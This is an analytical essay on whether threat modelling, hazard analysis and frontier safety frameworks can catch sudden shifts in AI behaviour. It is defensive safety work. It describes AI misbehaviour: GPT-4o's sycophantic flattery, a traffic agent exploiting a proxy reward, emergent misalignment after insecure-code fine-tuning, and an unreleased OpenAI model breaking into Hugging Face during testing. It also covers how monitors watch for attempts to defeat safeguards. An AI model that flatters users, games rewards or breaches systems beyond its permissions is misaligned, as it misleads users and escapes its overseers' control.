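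MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by friendly testers (MITRE, 2023). One case is an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has 16 tactics, each describing something an adversary is trying to do, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and has expanded its coverage of AI agents.

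The main example in Doshi and colleagues' paper is a failure that involves no adversary. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. An engineer using STRIDE could think of this failure under information disclosure. ATLAS would help less because its tactics all describe attacks.

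Next, the engineers choose safeguards. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends giving each tool only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for risky actions, keeping untrusted text apart from instructions, and logging what the system does. Tests and later reviews help show whether the work was good enough.

### The argument that it cannot work

The argument has four premises:

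1. Engineers derive threats from a description of the system.
2. That description leaves out how the system behaves beyond a transition.
3. Minor changes do not trigger a new review.
4. Engineers assume that test results hold at nearby settings.

The delivery robot shows how these combine. Its engineers test it with a weight of 0.63 on speed and see only the safe policy. When someone raises the weight to 0.64, the robot switches to the unsafe policy, but the engineers see no reason to test it again because the earlier results were good.

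Threat modelling by definition works from a description of the system, but engineers choose what to include in it. A table of the robot's possible policies and their scores would reveal the switch, which a diagram of its software would not show. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends making several representations because no single one is ideal.

In the traffic simulation, anyone who read the formula for the proxy reward and asked how to raise the average speed of all cars could have realised that keeping one car off the highway might work. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, and Pan and colleagues had designed their proxies to be flawed. A fair test would show people the nine proxies before any training and count how many of the exploits they list.

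The premise that the description leaves out behaviour beyond a transition is the strongest of the four. Khlaaf (2023) gives the reason in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, and Barez and colleagues also emphasise it. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. An analyst who read the 6,000 examples of insecure code might have predicted that the fine-tuned model would write insecure code, but nothing in the examples suggested that it would praise Nazis. A diagram of 24 identical agents would not show that the group would settle on the letter M, which even the agents' first choices did not reveal.

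Catalogues of known problems can fill gaps in a threat model only after someone has found the problem. A team that fine-tunes a model today can include emergent misalignment in its list of threats, but the first teams to encounter it could not have looked it up.

People can anticipate behaviour that the current system does not show. The sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a failure of testing and priorities more than of foresight. Staff had discussed the risk for some time before the update, and OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but it had not turned them into tests that a new version had to pass.

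The Manifesto tells teams to analyse a system early and often and to follow changes in its design. But most of the changes that cause sudden shifts would not appear in a design diagram. The robot has the same components, data flows and trust boundaries at 0.63 and at 0.64. A new weight decay, sampling temperature or random seed would not change the diagram either. A team could therefore follow this advice and never reopen its analysis. To catch these changes, it would need to list the settings as part of the system, with the range it has tested for each.

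OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update before releasing it. The company tests many minor adjustments separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model before release. This is sensible because, although twenty adjustments allow more than a million combinations, the developer only has to test the one it releases.

The evaluation missed sycophancy because the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (making up facts) and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Like much threat modelling, the process concentrated on adversaries, but a model can flatter its users even when no adversary is involved. OpenAI has since concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and has promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the evidence is only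 qualitative.

Testers tend to assume that results hold at nearby settings. Threat modelling does not require this assumption, which is unreliable near a transition. Song and Cai's agents went from reliable success to reliable failure as their tasks grew. Similarly, a calendar assistant that works well for someone with five meetings a week could fail for someone with 50. Infosecurity Magazine argues that engineers can offer only statistical assurances about AI because its output varies from run to run. Even those assurances apply only to the settings the engineers tested.

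### Two defences of the method

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* concedes at the start that "we cannot anticipate every misuse or emergent behavior in AI systems." It still defends threat modelling as a way to prepare for failures. Engineers assume the model will sometimes misunderstand what people want, and they limit the damage one failure can do, called the "blast radius". They decide what the system must never do, restrict its tools, record its actions and review their analysis often.

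Microsoft also advises engineers to rank risks by impact alone, rather than by the traditional method of multiplying likelihood by impact, and to use likelihood only to choose the response. A severe failure that happens once in a million interactions can still happen thousands of times a day in a system that people use worldwide.

Sudden shifts are another reason for this rule. In the example where a penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, raising the weight on speed from 0.65 to 0.70 makes the unsafe policy more than a hundred times as likely. Likelihood times impact rises by the same factor, though the possible harm has not changed.

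Limiting the damage works best when a model can do harm only through a tool, because a separate program can block the tool. It would have helped less with GPT-4o, where the flattering text was itself harmful. Microsoft tells engineers to plan for people relying too much on wrong answers, but a filter for flattery is much harder to build than a rule against deleting files.

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who helped write the Manifesto, defends the method more broadly. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) presents its questions as a common language for a whole business. *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Associates, 2026), his firm's account of a talk he gave in August, argues that the questions apply to any system, including language models.

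Shostack offers PHANTOM-B, a list of eight prompts for thinking about what can go wrong: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person), answers that nobody can explain, problems in the training data, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. One question he suggests is what happens if hallucinations are worse than the team hopes. This question is useful for sudden shifts because a team can answer it without knowing what might cause the increase or at which setting it might happen.

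PHANTOM-B deliberately leaves out threats that concern people who train models, even though those people control most of the settings that cause abrupt changes. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between training a model, running someone else's and calling one over the internet, and recommends a different threat catalogue for training. A company that only calls a model can still face a sudden shift when its supplier releases an update, and can do little except test the new version. Shostack also accepts that the best available defences for language models are probabilistic, not reliable.

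His colleague Adrienne Dandy goes further in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, arguing that threat modelling holds up better than any other security practice that AI is changing. Dandy offers no measurements to support this, and the firm has a commercial interest because it sells training in threat modelling. Even if Dandy is right that threat modelling holds up best, it could still miss most sudden shifts.

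### Hazard analysis as an alternative

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that threat modelling is the wrong tool for harm that an AI system causes, because it is a security method for protecting the system from its surroundings. Safety means protecting the surroundings from the system. For this, Khlaaf recommends hazard analysis of the whole system, where a hazard is any condition that can lead to harm. Threat modelling would be part of this analysis, since an attack is one kind of hazard.

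This criticism applies more to ATLAS than to the four questions. The question "what can go wrong" doesn't require an adversary, and the Manifesto warns against paying too much attention to adversaries. Microsoft's version also covers accidents. Still, the GPT-4o tests show that a focus on malicious users can draw attention away from other failures.

One well-known method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

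1. List the losses that matter to the people affected, the hazards that could lead to them, and the part of the system that the team can control.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what feedback the controller receives.
3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe, because a controller takes them, fails to take them, or gets their timing or duration wrong.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

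Doshi and colleagues adapted the method to the calendar assistant. The user values privacy and the user's colleagues value prompt notice, so leaks and late messages both count as losses. The researchers derived two precise rules from these losses. No email may contain information that is private to people other than its recipient unless the user has approved it, and every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee. A separate program would check each tool call before it runs, so the language model could not bypass the rules.

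Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length, quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the design lacked the rules. With the rules it found none, and ordinary rescheduling was still possible. The check covers a simplified model of the design, not a working product. In practice, the rules would also depend on private information being labelled correctly.

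If the labels are correct, these rules hold on both sides of any threshold. A new model version or an unusually full calendar might suddenly make the assistant careless, but the program would still stop it from emailing private details. The engineers would not need to know when or why the change happened.

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to an alarm for infections in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and programs that generate images. They found that retraining, an update or wider use can cause losses by changing what an AI system does faster than its safeguards adapt. Standard STPA rarely considers this source of loss because it assumes that a system's abilities are fixed.

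Analysts can use threat modelling to recognise that a sudden shift is possible, but not to predict which update will cause one. They can still prepare for it. An insulin pump, for example, could block any dose above a fixed limit, whatever its algorithm has learned.

STPA describes all interactions as control and feedback, which Rismani and colleagues acknowledge makes social influence hard to capture. This matters for groups of agents because a few committed agents can tip a whole group through social influence. STPA's results also depend on the analysts' judgement, and none of the three case studies involved AI agents that carry out tasks with tools.

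Khlaaf sees two further limits to hazard analysis. Engineers cannot estimate failure rates for AI systems as they can for older control systems, so they struggle to decide how much risk to tolerate. Many techniques for gaining confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, also do not work for behaviour that a model has learned. Hazard analysis therefore has the same problem as threat modelling, which is that a description of a system's design does not show how the system will behave.

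Khlaaf's own proposal helps more with changes to settings. It uses an idea from self-driving cars called an operational design domain, which is a precise description of the conditions in which a system should work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. For the calendar assistant, the domain could specify the model version, the sampling temperature and the largest number of events. Khlaaf's list of things to consider includes hyperparameters.

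A team could then require a new assessment whenever a setting leaves its domain, even if the diagram stays the same. It would also have to test the assistant throughout the domain, because a transition could lie between two settings where the assistant works well.

### How much of "cannot" survives

Engineers might want to foresee where the threshold for a sudden shift lies, what the system will do beyond it, or what harm could follow. The claim that threat modelling "cannot" anticipate sudden shifts doesn't distinguish between these three tasks.

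Threat modelling cannot locate a threshold. That takes a calculation or a sweep of the settings, though a precursor may sometimes give warning.

Threat modelling can sometimes identify the kind of behaviour that will appear. Someone could have worked out the traffic exploit from the proxy reward, and OpenAI's staff had thought of sycophancy. The broad effects of training on insecure code were much harder to guess. Nobody has measured how often analysts succeed, and examples that look obvious in hindsight probably make the method seem better than it is.

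Harm is the easiest of the three to foresee, at least for a system with narrow powers. The calendar assistant can only read and change events and send emails, whatever happens inside its language model. The possible harms are therefore few, and engineers can guard against most of them without predicting a shift.

A general chatbot has no such short list, and its developer can misjudge how people use it. OpenAI says people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery does more harm in that kind of advice than in an answer about a recipe. Microsoft advises teams to base their analysis on how people actually use a system. Doing so might have made a sycophancy test seem urgent before the update.

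## How safety frameworks allow for sudden shifts

As well as modelling threats, the largest AI developers use frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on when to test models for dangerous abilities and what to do about the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI, describes the original design, which Anthropic introduced in 2023. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks in their laws.

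A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models at intervals and adds safeguards as the models approach the threshold. This works well if the models' abilities grow only a little between tests.

### The odds of testing in time

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that from October 2024 the company had to run a full assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so using three times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient counts as a ninefold rise.

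Suppose an ability goes from rare to reliable while effective compute rises by a factor of 1.5, and that this could happen anywhere between two tests. On a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test falls inside the transition is its width divided by the interval:

ln 1.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.29

| Rise in compute between tests | Chance that a test falls inside the transition |
|---|---|
| 6-fold | 23% |
| 4-fold | 29% |
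| 2-fold | 58% |
| 1.5-fold | 100% |

With fourfold intervals, there is a 71% chance that the ability is rare at one test and reliable at the next. To guarantee a test during the transition, the developer would need about 3.4 times as many tests. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold rise, which gives the figure in the first row.

A developer that misses the transition can still detect the ability at the next test, but it will have less time to prepare safeguards and may already have used the more capable model internally.

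A safety margin is meant to give developers time to act before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in compute between current models and a threshold. If every test could show that reaching the threshold would take more than six times the current compute, and the next test came at four times, no model could cross the threshold unnoticed between tests.

It is hard to measure how far a model is from a threshold it has not reached. Suppose the odds of success at a dangerous task are (C/C₀)^k, where C is the model's compute, C₀ is the compute at which it succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply the odds rise. If success goes from 10% to 90% when compute grows by a factor of 1.5, k is about 10.8. A model with a quarter of C₀ then succeeds about once in three million attempts, and a test with a few thousand attempts would almost certainly record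 no successes. If the same rise takes a 20-fold increase in compute, k is about 1.5, and the model with a quarter of C₀ succeeds about 12% of the time.

Testers could do better in this example by measuring the probability of success directly, because the logarithm of the odds rises steadily. But that is hard for a task like a cyberattack, which has no single correct answer whose probability they could measure. Measuring probabilities also doesn't always help. On the exam questions Du and colleagues studied, even continuous scores stayed flat until the loss passed a threshold.

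In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The October 2024 policy replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

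### What the current rules require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still in force in December (Anthropic, 2026). Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which replaces an earlier test interval measured in compute. Between reports, it also analyses individual models that are significantly more capable, or that are used internally and could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

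Each Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month is now quite a long delay. If a new risk arises just after that date and doesn't trigger a separate analysis, up to seven months could pass before a Risk Report covers it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still using these thresholds in September.

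| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | report every three to six months, plus analyses of some individual models | before every covered release, and sometimes during development |
| Safety margin | no fixed figure | no fixed figure, but OpenAI treats measured ability as a lower bound |
| Forecasts | an expected doubling of the pace of AI progress can count towards the threshold for automated research | a forecast of severe risk can trigger an assessment during development |
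| Changes that trigger an assessment | significantly greater capability, or significantly greater risk from a model in internal use | new frontier models, much more capable agents, major changes in how people can use a model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability |

The last of OpenAI's triggers is partly circular, because the company may have to test an updated model to discover that its ability has unexpectedly grown. The framework also assumes that a model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures if it was fine-tuned, distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) or compressed from one below the High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but it assumes that small modifications have small effects.

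The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework that links to the Code and has separate headings for safety margins, forecasts, reassessment after material changes, and "safely derived models". OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the Code and California's law. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but the company still bases its internal decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

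### Changes that use almost no compute

A compute trigger suits abilities that appear as models grow, but many of the shifts in earlier sections need hardly any extra compute. Raising the delivery robot's weight on speed from 0.63 to 0.64 needs none, since the training run is just as long. If each example had 500 tokens, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code would add about a millionth to the training compute of a model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Connecting 24 finished models into a group adds nothing to their training compute.

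Anthropic's former six-month limit would eventually have caught some of these changes, because it counted improvements made after the main training. Capability-based triggers, such as those in both current frameworks, can catch an update that makes a model much better at cyberattacks, no matter how little compute the update used.

Safety frameworks are less suited to changes in what a model tends to do than to changes in its capabilities. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code may make it more likely to cause harm without making it more capable. Anthropic's policy would not require a separate analysis for the public release of an equally capable model with worse tendencies, although the next Risk Report would have to cover it. The company also publishes a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, when it releases a new model.

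OpenAI's framework had the same gap when the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The company had published version 2 of the framework ten days before it finished rolling out the update. Sycophancy fits none of the three tracked areas. OpenAI had also just moved persuasion out of the framework because it did not meet the definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

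Changes that users make are even harder to cover. OpenAI reassesses a model when it significantly changes the conditions of use, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune the model. But it cannot run a new assessment each time a customer raises the sampling temperature or connects another ten agents.

### What the remedies cost

Training a model several times with different random seeds shows whether a recipe gives the same result each time. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one run in ten, a developer needs 29 runs. Developers can do this many runs for small models and for some fine-tuning, but not for the main training of the largest models. Testing the exact weights they plan to release partly removes the need for repeated runs. The runs then matter mainly when developers retrain the model, since the same recipe could produce a different outcome.

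**Sweeps around the chosen setting** address jumps caused by reward weights, penalties and data mixtures. Trying one higher and one lower value for each of five settings takes 10 extra runs. Trying every combination takes 242 extra runs, but would also catch changes that are harmful only together. Sweeps of sampling temperature, task length and the number of agents take much less compute because the model doesn't have to be retrained, so a developer could test these settings well beyond their normal range.

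**Testing every update** catches a shift whatever its cause, provided a test for the behaviour exists. It takes staff time as well as computing. Anthropic dropped its original three-month interval because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. As a compromise, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves expert investigations for cases that need them.

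OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update with a small group of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had added to the reward. If the reward favoured flattery, the trial would tend to favour it too, so it was a poor independent check.

**Staged release** exposes a model to situations that testers did not think of. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations, but would appear about ten times in a million real ones. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and said that it would explain the known limitations of incremental updates. These changes address the original failure, and the alpha phase and hands-on testing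 could also reveal behaviour that no existing test covers. But people must recognise the problem, and flattery is harder to recognise as a problem because many users like it.

**Rollback** limits how long a fault lasts. Restoring a saved copy of the weights restores the old model exactly, even if training showed hysteresis. Hysteresis can still matter outside the model. In the equations for groups of agents, a population tipped by a committed minority keeps the new choice after the minority leaves. If the agents kept their memories, restoring the old model might not undo that shift. Rollback also can't recall weights that a developer has published or bring back files that an agent has deleted.

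**Continuous monitoring** checks a model while it is running, including during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever caused them, but it was not built to detect that a model has become too agreeable.

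### Do the existing margins suffice?

One reason to think safety frameworks allow for sudden shifts is that developers test major new models before releasing them. If the tests are good, they will detect an ability that has jumped since the previous model before the public can use it. Many reported jumps also came from strict scoring, and nobody has shown a sharp transition in a dangerous ability of a large model. A complete cyberattack, for example, requires many skills, which may improve at different times and make the overall rise in ability more gradual. OpenAI also tries to measure the most a model can do by giving it the best available tools and testing versions that rarely refuse.

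OpenAI's experience with its model Astra partly supports this view. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reported that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The change of rating does not show that the ability jumped, because a steadily improving model would also cross the cutoff at some point. But the tests identified the problem before release, and OpenAI tightened security and paused the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

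However, a model can cause harm before release, which weakens this argument. In a separate incident, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". A margin that depends on predicting a model's ability fails when the prediction is wrong, whether the ability jumped or the company misjudged it.

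OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Smaller runs are a sensible precaution because they can reveal faults in the rewards and monitoring at lower cost, but they don't guarantee that a larger run will go well. In the highway-merge experiment, small networks behaved well under the same flawed reward that larger ones exploited.

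The tests can also stop being informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of the autonomy tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too close to the maximum for them to measure further progress, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Such a survey can reveal things a test would miss, but it cannot measure how far a model is from a threshold.

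Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Its argument that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely rests partly on experience with earlier models, which would be a poor guide after such a change. The argument also rests on direct assessments of the current models and on safeguards meant to limit the harm if those assessments are wrong. Neither requires the company to know where a transition lies, so they are a better answer to sudden shifts than a numerical margin that nobody can yet measure.
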